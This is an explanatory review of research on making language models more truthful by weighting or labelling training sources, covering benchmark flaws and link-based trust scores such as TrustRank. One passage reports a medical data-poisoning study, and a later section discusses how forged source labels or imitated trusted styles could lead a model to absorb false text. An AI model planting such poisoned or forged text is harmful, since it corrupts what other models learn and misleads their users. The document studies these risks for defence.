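Removing Wikipedia hardly mattered, perhaps because so much of the web repeats it. Longpre and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for academic papers, whose topics also come up in books and on web pages. Specialist sources mattered more in their own field. Without PubMed, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8.

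These results are evidence against large gains from a small trusted collection, but they don't settle much about truthfulness, which none of the evaluations measured directly. The researchers fine-tuned every model on question answering before the tests, and many of the tests supply a passage that contains the answer. A model can do well on these by reading carefully, even if it would state falsehoods when asked the same questions without the passage. The scores for single categories also vary widely. Removing Wikipedia raised scores on one group of tasks by 7.2 and lowered them on another by 5.3, so an average change of −0.3 is probably noise.

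### Adding true text and adding false text

The closest thing to a direct test is in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), where Lee, Ping and colleagues took a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters and continued its training on Wikipedia alone. This is an extreme case of weighting by reliability, though it comes after pretraining. They then had the model continue the start of a text and compared the output with the relevant Wikipedia article. They measured the share of named entities (people, places, dates and so on) in the output that did not appear in the article, and the share of generated statements that a sentence in the article directly supported.

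| Model and training | Entity errors | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Further training on Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with the article's title before every sentence | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, learning only from the second half of each sentence | 31.6% | 7.6% |
| Original model, always choosing the likeliest next token | 39.9% | 12.9% |

Training on more Wikipedia made no difference to truthfulness, even though answers were also checked against Wikipedia, which should have favoured a model trained on it. However, the original model had already learned from Wikipedia during pretraining, so more training on it may have taught the model little. A source missing from the original corpus might have helped more.

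Putting the article's title in front of each sentence cut entity errors by a third, using the same source. Lee and colleagues explain that training splits documents into pieces, and a sentence like "He previously served as a U.S. senator" is useless once it is separated from the name it refers to. Some of the improvement may come from the model mentioning the article's subject more often, since the share of supported statements rose much less. But the comparison suggests that a developer could waste a high weight on accurate text that the model can't connect to its subject.

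Alber and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, adding medical misinformation to training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the data, harmful completions rose by 4.8% compared with models trained on clean data, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

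The toy model helps to explain how a 0.001% share of false text can matter. The effect depends on the share among documents about the same question, and a corpus may contain very few documents about a particular treatment. To see where false text could enter, Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in each part of the Pile. Most of the mentions were in PubMed's papers and abstracts, which are much harder for an outsider to alter than the open web. Upweighting PubMed would therefore raise r for most medical questions. But names of specific drugs were among the rarest terms, so there is little text about them to upweight. The experiment shows that a small amount of false text does harm, but it is still unknown how much of that harm a higher weight for PubMed would prevent.

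### Correcting claims during pretraining

Some newer methods act on individual statements rather than sources. Liu and colleagues start with a list of known facts, ask the model to complete each one, and collect its most probable wrong answers. They then train the model to make the true answer more likely relative to those wrong answers, while continuing ordinary next-token prediction on the true statements. They do this in a further round of training after pretraining.

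On PopQA, a factual test that includes many obscure subjects, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. Ordinary training on the same facts raised it to 30.0%, so about two thirds of the gain came from showing the model more true statements, which is what a source weight tries to do. But these statements were short and directly stated the facts to be tested, whereas a newspaper archive may contain the relevant sentence only once. The training set also contained about 13,000 PopQA questions, nearly as many as the entire test, so the scores probably measure how well the model remembered facts it had just been taught.

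Training a model on true statements doesn't always make it more accurate either. When the team gave Llama 3 the same ordinary training, its PopQA accuracy fell from 23.7% to 13.4%, while the full method raised it to 50.2%. But the full method also lowered the Qwen model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 71.8 to 66.1.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) split each training document into a beginning and a 128-token continuation. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 16 continuations of its own. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each one for hallucinations and general quality, and the smaller model learned to favour the best over the worst. Its average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6. Ordinary training on the same corpus, which its builders had already filtered heavily for quality, reached only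 44.0.

That is a large difference, but the same judge graded the training and most of the tests, so the model may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. The two TruthfulQA scores, which rose by 6.2 and 7.0 points compared with ordinary training, are safer evidence because they are multiple choice and need no judge. All the factuality experiments started from an already pretrained model, and the runs from scratch covered only safety, so it isn't clear how well the method would improve factuality when training from scratch.

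It also doesn't remove the need to know which sources are reliable. The judge is instructed to assume that the human-written continuation is accurate and to use it as the main reference, together with its own general knowledge. If a document contains a plausible falsehood that the judge doesn't recognise, the judge could give full marks to a model that repeats it and mark down one that corrects it.

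### What truthfulness tests measure

TruthfulQA, the best-known test, consists of 817 questions about common misconceptions. It measures what *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that these falsehoods appear frequently in training data. The test therefore matches the toy model well, since many documents support the wrong answer. However, *TruthfulQA* warns that a high score doesn't imply truthfulness in specialised fields such as medicine or law, where bad advice would do the most damage.

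A model can also score well because of how the answers are worded. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, studied the current version, which pairs one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. A simple classifier that never saw the questions picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, using only six features such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Negation was the most useful, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial. This complicates tests of source weights, because reliable sources may hedge and deny more than others, and a model that had only learned their tone could score higher without having learned any new facts. The team released a reduced set of 476 pairs in which these features are almost no help in identifying the correct answer.

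HaluEval, another popular test, has a worse version of the problem. In its question-answering part, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so length alone is nearly enough to identify the true answer. This affects tests in which a model chooses between the two, but Tan and colleagues had their model write its own answers, so the length difference probably didn't inflate their scores. Models may also have seen test questions in training, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence of this for TruthfulQA.

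Other tests measure other things:

| Test | Task | Limitation for judging source weights |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short answers to factual questions | Doesn't cover errors in longer text |
| PopQA | Recall of facts, many of them obscure | Mostly tests missing knowledge, not popular falsehoods |
| FActScore | Longer text, split into single facts for checking | Depends on the reference text, often Wikipedia |
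| FactualityPrompts (Lee and colleagues) | Free continuation of a given text | Counts a true detail as an error if the Wikipedia article omits it |

The choice of test can reverse a result. In the original TruthfulQA experiments, larger models tended to be less truthful. Lee and colleagues found the opposite with their own test, where entity errors fell from 63.7% in a model with 126 million parameters to 33.3% in one with 530 billion. Both results can be true, because a larger model remembers more facts and also more popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA also counts how many answers are informative, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood.

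General benchmarks are an even poorer guide to truthfulness. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both raised benchmark scores, but scores can rise because a model reads, reasons or handles exam questions better. Multiple-choice exams also list the correct answer among the options, while in ordinary use a model has no such list and may produce a popular falsehood. In the poisoning experiment, harmful medical statements became more common while benchmark scores stayed the same. An improved benchmark score is therefore a reason to use a quality filter, but it isn't evidence that the filter makes a model more truthful.

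### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only the reliability weights of sources and then measured truthfulness. Isolating the effect of reliability is difficult because reliable sources also tend to be better written, more formal and concentrated on certain topics, so any weight that favours them favours these traits too.

A convincing experiment would train several models on the same number of tokens from a pool in which every source has a reliability rating. One group of models would use natural weights, and another would use weights that rise with reliability. For a third group, which provides the most important comparison, the researchers would shuffle the second group's weights among sources that match in topic, style, length and quality score. These models would repeat as much text as the second group, but without regard to reliability. If the second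 and third groups improved equally over the first, the reliability of the sources would not explain the improvement.

The researchers could also plant invented facts in the pool, as in the biography experiment, so that they know how many documents support each side. With a weight of 7, the toy model predicts that a fact with 10 trusted documents against 90 others will go from a 10% share to 44%, which shouldn't change the trained model's most likely answer. A fact with 30 trusted documents against 70 others should go from 30% to 75%, enough to become the most likely answer. The experiment would have to measure probabilities as well as final answers, because the first shift wouldn't show up in the answers alone.

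Small trial models may not be enough. In Krestnikov's main experiment, the advantage of correct answers over random errors appeared only in the 86-million-parameter model and not in the smaller ones, but the trial models used to set the Dolma 3 mix had just 30 million parameters. Testing a single finished model would also be risky. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that alternate during pretraining between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true, so two models could differ just because their training stopped at different moments. Researchers would need to do several training runs, test the model at many points in each, and test again after fine-tuning.

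The planted facts that no trusted documents support would be a useful check. If answers about them improved as much as the other answers, something other than a larger share of true statements would have to be causing the improvement.

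## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A fixed source weight changes only how often a model trains on a text. A developer could instead label each document with its source and let the model learn how much to trust each source. This needs no reliability ratings, and the model might learn to trust a site on some subjects but not others, which a single weight for the whole site can't express.

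Next-token prediction gives a model some incentive to learn which sources to trust. If an encyclopedia's statements agree with the rest of the corpus, remembering them helps to predict other documents, while remembering a hoax site's statements mostly doesn't. But training rewards agreement with the rest of the corpus rather than truth, so a source that repeats a widespread falsehood would look reliable.

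### Learning from tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the idea with facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training documents were questions and answers about an alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions that linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The reliable tag marked definitions that named a person who fitted the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag named the wrong person, so "abc" might be defined as Socrates when the answers about abc described someone else.

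The experiment then ran in two stages:

1. The team fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the definitions and the questions. These were separate documents, so the model could learn what a tag meant only by connecting one document with another.
2. They trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, but with no questions about them. This time every definition was correct.

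Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, since the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well and had no questions to practise on. The first stage must therefore have made the model learn more from new text that carried the reliable tag. The paper calls this implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training had taught the model something about how to learn.

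Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as "small but significant" and give its size only in plots, averaged over 20 runs. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, accuracy was lower overall but the gap between the tags was wider. The effect first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Part of that growth may be because larger models have learned more facts, since a model has to have learned where Socrates lived before it can detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared, though weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it doesn't depend on earlier pretraining.

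One result is hard to fit into this account. As a control, the second stage included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, though one would expect the new tag to fall between the other two. The team couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they combined both stages into one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. If real models behave this way, they might give a newly registered site with no record as much weight as an established one.

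The team also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training data also contained answers that contradicted the false definitions.

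The cause of this effect is only partly clear. Each training document pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. After the first stage, the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag was better aligned with the gradients of the questions about its alias, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The effect faded when the model learned from more documents at each step, but its general performance also fell, so the cause is hard to isolate. On the question about names, the effect appeared only if the definition put the alias before the person. Real documents state facts in different orders, so this could limit the effect outside the laboratory.

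*Taken out of context* describes an experiment with named sources instead of random tags. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one of the outlets. The researchers varied the share that matched TechNews, fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this data, and asked it to describe the other 20 chatbots.

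| How often TechNews was right | How often the model followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model's trust in TechNews wasn't proportional to the outlet's reliability. At 75% reliability, the model followed TechNews 92% of the time. That is reasonable for a model that has to choose one answer, but it also means repeating most of TechNews's mistakes. Being wrong one time in ten didn't reduce TechNews's influence. The 60% in the last row suggests a slight preference for TechNews that its record didn't justify.

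This test only required the model to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to behave like the chatbot that the better source had described, the early results were inconclusive. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), both experiments can be seen as inference to an explanation, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because that explains evidence scattered across its training data.

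Both experiments had two or three sources with dozens or hundreds of statements to judge them by, and the rest of the data showed which sources were right. Judging sources is much harder on the web. In the DCLM corpus, only about 2% of domains have more than 100 documents. These domains hold 65% of the documents, but the rest come from a very large number of sites with hardly any record to learn from.

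### Labels in pretraining

Adding the labels is easy, because crawlers already store the address of every page. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line giving its domain, such as Wikipedia's. The model reads this line but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% uses plain documents, so that the finished model also works without labels. A model that had labels throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels.

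With the full method, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels cut the required data by a third. The gain appeared in three corpora and in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but the team could afford only one run of each experiment.

On TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. This is weak evidence that labels make models more truthful. The test is small, so each score has a margin of error of more than three points either way. The ordinary model trained on more data scored 37.8, as did a model trained on text selected by a quality filter.

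Gao and colleagues then changed the labels to see which part of them mattered.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain replaced by a random string | 56.7 |
| Topic in two or three words, written by a language model | 56.6 |

MeCo worked as well when a random string replaced each domain's real name, so the model doesn't need to connect "Wikipedia" with an encyclopedia's reputation, only to know which documents belong together. Topic labels did about as well, even though they give no information about the source. The team offers two explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and prioritise them, which would be a learned source weight, or it may organise what it reads better without distinguishing good sources from bad. The scores fit both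 explanations, so MeCo's success doesn't show that the model has learned which sources to trust.

The gain may also depend on the training set-up. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several labels in 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They left the label empty for a random tenth of the corpus instead of saving unlabelled text for the end of training.

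| Label | Average without examples | Average with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Domain, with plain text at the end (MeCo) | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only the full address on its own helped, and only when the prompt included five worked examples. With those examples, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. A longer prompt probably gives the model more clues about what kind of document it is continuing. Fan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain from MeCo, and suggest that differences in the data, the models or the evaluation software may explain why.

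Their finding that quality scores don't help may reflect the limits of these particular scores more than those of reliability labels in general. A classifier computes the scores from the text alone, so they add little information that the model couldn't infer from the text itself. FineWeb-Edu also contains only the higher-scoring pages, which leaves little variation in scores to learn from. A reliability rating based on a publisher's record would add information from outside the text, but none of these experiments included one.

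The two papers disagree about topics, perhaps because their topic labels differ in detail. Fan and colleagues sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, whereas the topic labels in the MeCo experiments could be as specific as "technology leader biography". *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that models trained with finer labels represent a document's topic better, and that the domain and the rest of the address each contribute. The domain usually indicates format and quality, and the rest indicates the topic. So part of the benefit of an address may have nothing to do with the source.

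### Labels and the capacity for facts

Benchmark averages can hide changes in factual knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this knowledge directly by training small models on invented biographies and calculating how many bits of information the models had stored. A model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

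They then mixed the biographies with junk text. When junk made up seven eighths of the tokens, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. Putting the same special token in front of every useful document, without telling the model what it meant, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Showing the model each fact 300 times without the token reduced the loss only to threefold.

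This effect is much larger than in the pretraining experiments, and it is the best argument for labels over fixed weights. Developers can't repeat a small source very often before the benefit runs out, but labeling it takes almost no extra work. In its slides, *Physics of Language Models* recommends putting domain names at the front of all pretraining data.

The experiment is also far cleaner than the web. It had one useful source and one useless one, and a label separated them perfectly. Usefulness didn't depend on truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that it depended on how often documents about the same subject came up, not on whether they agreed with other data. A site that repeats the same falsehoods on every page would presumably count as useful too.

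The gain from a label may also be hard to predict from small trials. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mixture of web text and a small, fact-rich source. They found that how much a model learns from that source can jump when the model's size or the source's share of the mixture passes a threshold. A label might therefore make a large difference near a threshold and very little elsewhere.

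### How well finished models judge sources

Most models train on text without source labels, but they may still learn something about which sources are reliable. An early benchmark from Google, *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), measured how often a model agreed with fact-checkers about disputed claims. As PaLM 2 models got larger, their accuracy rose from near chance to as much as 80%. The benchmark measures whether a model has learned the views of trusted publishers, but not whether it associates those views with the publishers.

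Newer tests give the model documents to read and check whether it relies on the trustworthy ones. This skill differs from learning selectively in training, but it matters more and more as models search the web. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had a language model write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times down to fan fiction and rambling texts by unknown authors. Each document came with the web address of its supposed source, and every prompt told the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy documents.

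The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document answers the question, so the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one give different answers. In the third, the model writes a summary from a good source and a bad one, and it fails if a fact found only in the bad one gets in. These are the failure rates when the bad source was a text by an unknown author and the good one, where there was one, was Britannica:

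| Model | Only a bad source | Sources disagree | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |

The middle column shows that the models can tell a bad source from a better one when they have both. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were especially good at this. But with no better source available, nearly all of the models repeated what the bad one said. Size didn't reliably help, and within the Llama and Gemma families, large models did hardly better than small ones.

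The models also failed to act on their own stated judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source and should be used with caution, but its summary mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. When a Reuters article and an unreliable one disagreed about the colour of a shirt, it wrote that Reuters was more trustworthy but still answered that it didn't know the colour.

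The articles in the Reuters comparison were real, apart from one invented detail in each. GPT-4o's failure rate was 29%, up from 20% with the synthetic documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 24%, up from 9%. Ahdritz and Kleiman think this is because both articles were written as news, so the difference in style was smaller. If so, the models had been relying partly on style, which would be natural after pretraining on text with no labels. They suggest training with source labels, but didn't test a model trained that way.

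All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well do better. More recently, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested models from the Gemma and Qwen families on multiple-choice questions with four options. Each prompt mentioned a predictor's answer and stated how often that predictor was right. The model should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 3 × A / (1 − A), where A is the predictor's accuracy. This is the factor that truth discovery uses for a source when there are three wrong options. At 25% accuracy it equals 1, so the suggestion should change nothing, and at 0% it equals 0, so the model should rule the option out. Yet both models shifted substantially towards the suggested answer at 25%, and even at 0%. They had been told exactly how reliable the source was but failed to use that information correctly, as in the SMeL Test.

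### Who can write the label

A model that learns to trust a source has to recognise it by some marker, and anyone who can write that marker can benefit from the trust. The marker is hardest to forge when the developer adds it. In MeCo, for example, each page's domain comes from the crawl, so a spammer can't put a newspaper's domain on a page hosted elsewhere.

A spammer can still choose a domain name that sounds reliable. Gao and colleagues showed that names affect a trained model by putting different domains in front of test questions. On a test of common sense, a real trivia site's domain raised the score from 54.7 to 60.9, while the domain of the anonymous forum 4chan lowered it to 53.6. Invented domains such as "factquizmaster" also raised the average over all ten benchmarks, from 56.7 to 57.2. The model had never seen these domains in training, so it must have been responding to the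 words in them. The experiment changed only what the model wrote, and it has yet to be shown that a model also learns more from pages with such names. Replacing domains with random strings would prevent this manipulation, apparently without lowering benchmark scores.

The label's format also affects how easily a page could forge it. In MeCo, the label is an ordinary line of text, so a page could begin with an identical line naming a more respected site. Fan and colleagues enclose the label between two reserved tokens, which a page can't reproduce as long as the developer's software treats any imitation as plain text. Neither team tested such an attack.

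Even if source labels are protected, an author can still imitate a trusted source in the text itself. The final part of MeCo's training and most user prompts have no labels, so the model has to rely on clues that any author can copy, such as a byline or a newspaper's style. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model in a similar way, if enough text supports them consistently. In their experiment with 95% reliable tags, the model favored false statements with the trusted tag over true ones with the other tag, which suggests that a copied marker could lead a model to accept false text.

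Such an attack could also be hard to trace. With fixed weights, a developer can look up how much influence each source was given. Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied a simple classifier to their model's internal state as it answered questions about an alias. The classifier couldn't tell which tag the alias's definition had carried, even though the tags had affected what the model learned.

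## How trust spreads along links: PageRank, TrustRank and their successors

An author can copy a newspaper's style, but a link from another site is harder to get because someone else usually has to add it. Search engines have relied on such links since the late 1990s. They rank a page partly by how well its words match the query and partly by its importance. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) describes importance as global popularity, measured by incoming links. Links form the web graph, a network whose nodes are pages or whole sites.

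Spammers soon learned to build pages just to link to their other pages. Researchers responded with scores that start from sites a person has checked and pass trust outward along links. A corpus builder has much the same problem, with ratings for a few thousand sites and none for millions of others.

### PageRank as a random walk

PageRank, the importance score behind Google's original search engine, imagines a surfer who clicks at random forever. On each page, the surfer follows one of the links with probability α, usually 0.85. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. For a web of N pages, it is

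r(p) = α × Σ r(q) / k(q) + (1 − α) / N

where the sum runs over the pages q that link to p, and k(q) is the number of links on page q. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page also links to many others. Because every score depends on other scores, a computer starts with equal scores and applies the equation repeatedly until they settle.

The last term gives each page a small score even if nobody links to it. A spammer who creates a thousand pages gets a thousand of these scores and can use links to pass most of their value to one target.

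### Restarting the walk at trusted seeds

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed where the surfer lands after a jump. The surfer no longer picks any page on the web, but always returns to one of a few trusted seeds, which are sites that a person has checked. The trust scores satisfy

t = αMt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of all trust scores. The list d splits a total of 1 equally among the seeds and gives every other page zero. M is a table that replaces the sum in PageRank. Its entry for pages p and q is 1/k(q) if q links to p, and zero otherwise. If every entry in d were 1/N, the result would be ordinary PageRank.

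TrustRank assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. Spam pages exist to mislead search engines and offer readers little, so people who run good sites have little reason to link to them. Spam pages, however, often link to good ones. The assumption can break down when spammers post links on unmoderated message boards or build a honey pot, a useful resource such as a copy of Unix documentation that also contains hidden links to spam. Other sites link to the resource in good faith and so pass trust to the spam.

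The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Rank the candidates for seeds. Trust flows outward, so a good seed is one from which links lead to many other pages. Finding the best possible set is computationally infeasible on a large graph, so the algorithm runs PageRank with every link reversed. Pages score highly if they link to many pages that in turn link to many more.
2. Have a person inspect the highest-ranked candidates and keep the good ones.
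3. Divide a starting score of 1 equally among the seeds.
4. Apply the formula about 20 times. Each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to, and α shrinks the amount that it passes on.

Damping shrinks the score at each link because the chance of reaching a bad page grows with distance from the seeds. With α at 0.85, a page five links down a single chain receives at most 44% of the trust at the start, and a page ten links down at most 20%. Splitting divides a page's score among its links because people probably take less care over each link when a page has hundreds of them.

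Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate TrustRank on a web of four good pages and three bad ones, with two of the good pages as seeds. The algorithm makes two mistakes. A good page with no incoming links gets a trust score of zero, and a bad page gets 0.13 because a seed links to it, slightly more than the 0.12 of another good page.

### One link into a spam farm

A small example shows how much a single mistaken link can matter. Suppose the seed A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links back to A. To promote a target page S, a spammer links it to three farm pages, each of which links back to S. No links connect these four pages to the rest of the web.

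Since A is the only seed, it alone gets the restart score of 0.15. The equations for the honest pages are

A = 0.15 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.85 × A/2 = 0.425 × A

C = 0.425 × A + 0.85 × B = 0.786 × A

Substituting the last line into the first gives A = 0.15 + 0.668 × A, so A = 0.452. B is then 0.192 and C is 0.356. S can receive trust only from its farm pages, which can receive it only from S. The three farm pages together hold 0.85 × S and pass on 85% of that, so S = 0.7225 × S, which is true only if S is zero.

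Now B adds a link to S, perhaps because a spammer has posted it in a comment. B splits its score between C and S, so less trust returns to A. Solving the equations again gives A = 0.309 and B = 0.131. B's link passes 0.85 × 0.131/2 = 0.0558 to S, and the farm sends back most of what S passes to it:

S = 0.0558 + 0.7225 × S

S = 0.0558 / 0.2775 = 0.201

The same calculation for PageRank uses a restart score of 0.15/7 for each of the seven pages.

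| Page | PageRank before | PageRank after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| S (spam target) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Three farm pages together | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.17 |

PageRank ranks S above every honest page before any page outside the farm links to it. TrustRank gives S a score of zero at that point, but one bad link from outside the farm lifts S above C, an honest page that the seed links to. Most of S's trust score then comes from the farm, which multiplies the trust arriving at S by 1/0.2775, or about 3.6. Without the farm pages, S would have a score of only 0.056.

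Unlike under PageRank, though, adding pages to the farm doesn't help. With 3,000 farm pages instead of three, S would still have a trust score of 0.20, because these pages have no restart score of their own. TrustRank therefore makes mass-produced pages much less useful to a spammer and links from trusted parts of the web more useful. On the real web, where trust spreads over millions of sites, one link like B's would usually pass on far less trust.

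### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on every page that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31 million sites and treated all the links from one site to another as a single link.

Choosing the seeds took a lot of manual work. Many of the sites with the highest reversed PageRank were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its outgoing links. The team took the top 25,000 sites and removed those not listed in any major web directory, leaving about 7,900. Gyöngyi then inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable owner, such as a government body, an educational institution or a company, because sites with such owners seemed less likely to deteriorate.

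To evaluate the scores, the team sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. The top bucket contained only 86 sites, while the lowest contained 5 million. Gyöngyi inspected 50 random sites from each bucket. About a quarter were unusable, mostly because they were empty or no longer existed, and the remaining 748 included 135 spam sites. The team then made TrustRank buckets with the same numbers of sites.

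| | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| Spam near the top | Almost 20% of the second bucket | Virtually none in the top five buckets |
| Spam further down | Peaks at 50% in buckets 9 and 10 | 31% in bucket 11 |

Spam sites in the second PageRank bucket fell by seven buckets on average under TrustRank, while most reputable sites stayed about where they were. This is good evidence that 178 seeds can protect the top of a ranking. However, one of the researchers made all the judgements, and the team acknowledges the risk of bias.

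TrustRank scores are much less useful for filtering a whole collection. Keeping only the sites in the top ten TrustRank buckets would raise the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86% and discard 45% of the good sites. A search engine can accept this because users rarely look beyond the first results, but a corpus builder needs text from far down the list. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a score of zero.

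### Passing distrust backwards

A low trust score can mean that a site is spam or simply that few links lead to it from the seeds. Anti-TrustRank looks for spam directly. It starts with known spam pages and runs TrustRank's calculation with the links reversed, so that distrust passes from a page to the pages that link to it. Like TrustRank, it assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones, so a page that links to spam is probably spam too.

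The best starting points are spam pages with high PageRank. Many links lead to them, so following links backwards for a few steps reaches many pages. Some of these are likely to be other prominent spam pages, the kind that do the most harm in search results.

The drawback is that an honest page can inherit distrust because of a link that a spammer planted. Suppose an inspector marks S as spam after B has linked to it. B and the three farm pages all link to S, so each receives a quarter of the distrust that S passes back. B then passes distrust to A, the only page that links to it. When the scores settle, each farm page has 0.07, B has 0.13 and A has 0.18. A is the trusted seed and never linked to S, yet it ends up with more distrust than a page built for spam. The tight loop between A, B and C exaggerates the effect, but a large site with many careless links could have a similar problem.

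### Spam mass

Spam mass measures how much of a page's high rank is due to spam, which Anti-TrustRank doesn't show. It divides the page's PageRank score into the part that comes from good pages and the part that comes from spam. This is possible because PageRank is additive. Every page contributes its restart score, and links carry each contribution around the graph independently, so the contributions to a page's score can be separated.

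If r(p) is a page's full PageRank and g(p) is the part that starts at good pages, then the spam mass is r(p) − g(p). Dividing by the full score gives the relative spam mass:

m(p) = 1 − g(p) / r(p)

In the worked graph, S has a PageRank of 0.274 before B links to it. None of that comes from good pages, so its relative spam mass is 100%. After the link, its PageRank rises to 0.371, of which 0.096 comes from A, B and C, so its relative spam mass falls to 74%. C's relative spam mass is zero both before and after the link. A search engine could use relative spam mass to penalise S without penalising a popular honest page with the same PageRank.

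Nobody has a complete list of good pages, so g(p) has to be estimated from a sample of known ones. If the sample is small, pages seem to get more of their PageRank from spam than they really do. For example, if A is the only known good page and the calculation starts with A's restart score alone, C appears to owe 70% of its PageRank to spam. The usual remedy is to scale up the sample's restart scores until they represent the estimated number of good pages. If A represents all three honest pages, the estimate for C falls to 11% and the estimate for S is 77%, close to its true value. This works only if the sample is well spread. Honest sites that the sample rarely links to, such as a group of sites in another language, will still seem to have a high spam mass.

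### Seeds that favour some subjects

The choice of seeds also affects how TrustRank treats different subjects. As Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, point out, trust scores are additive too. If m seeds fall into several topics, with m(i) seeds in topic i, then

t = Σ (m(i) / m) × t(i)

where t(i) contains the scores that the seeds of topic i would produce on their own. With 100 seeds about sport and 10 about image processing, the sport scores count ten times as much. A spam page that tricks a sports site into linking to it can then outrank an honest page about image processing. Popular subjects probably attract more spammers as well, which would make this worse.

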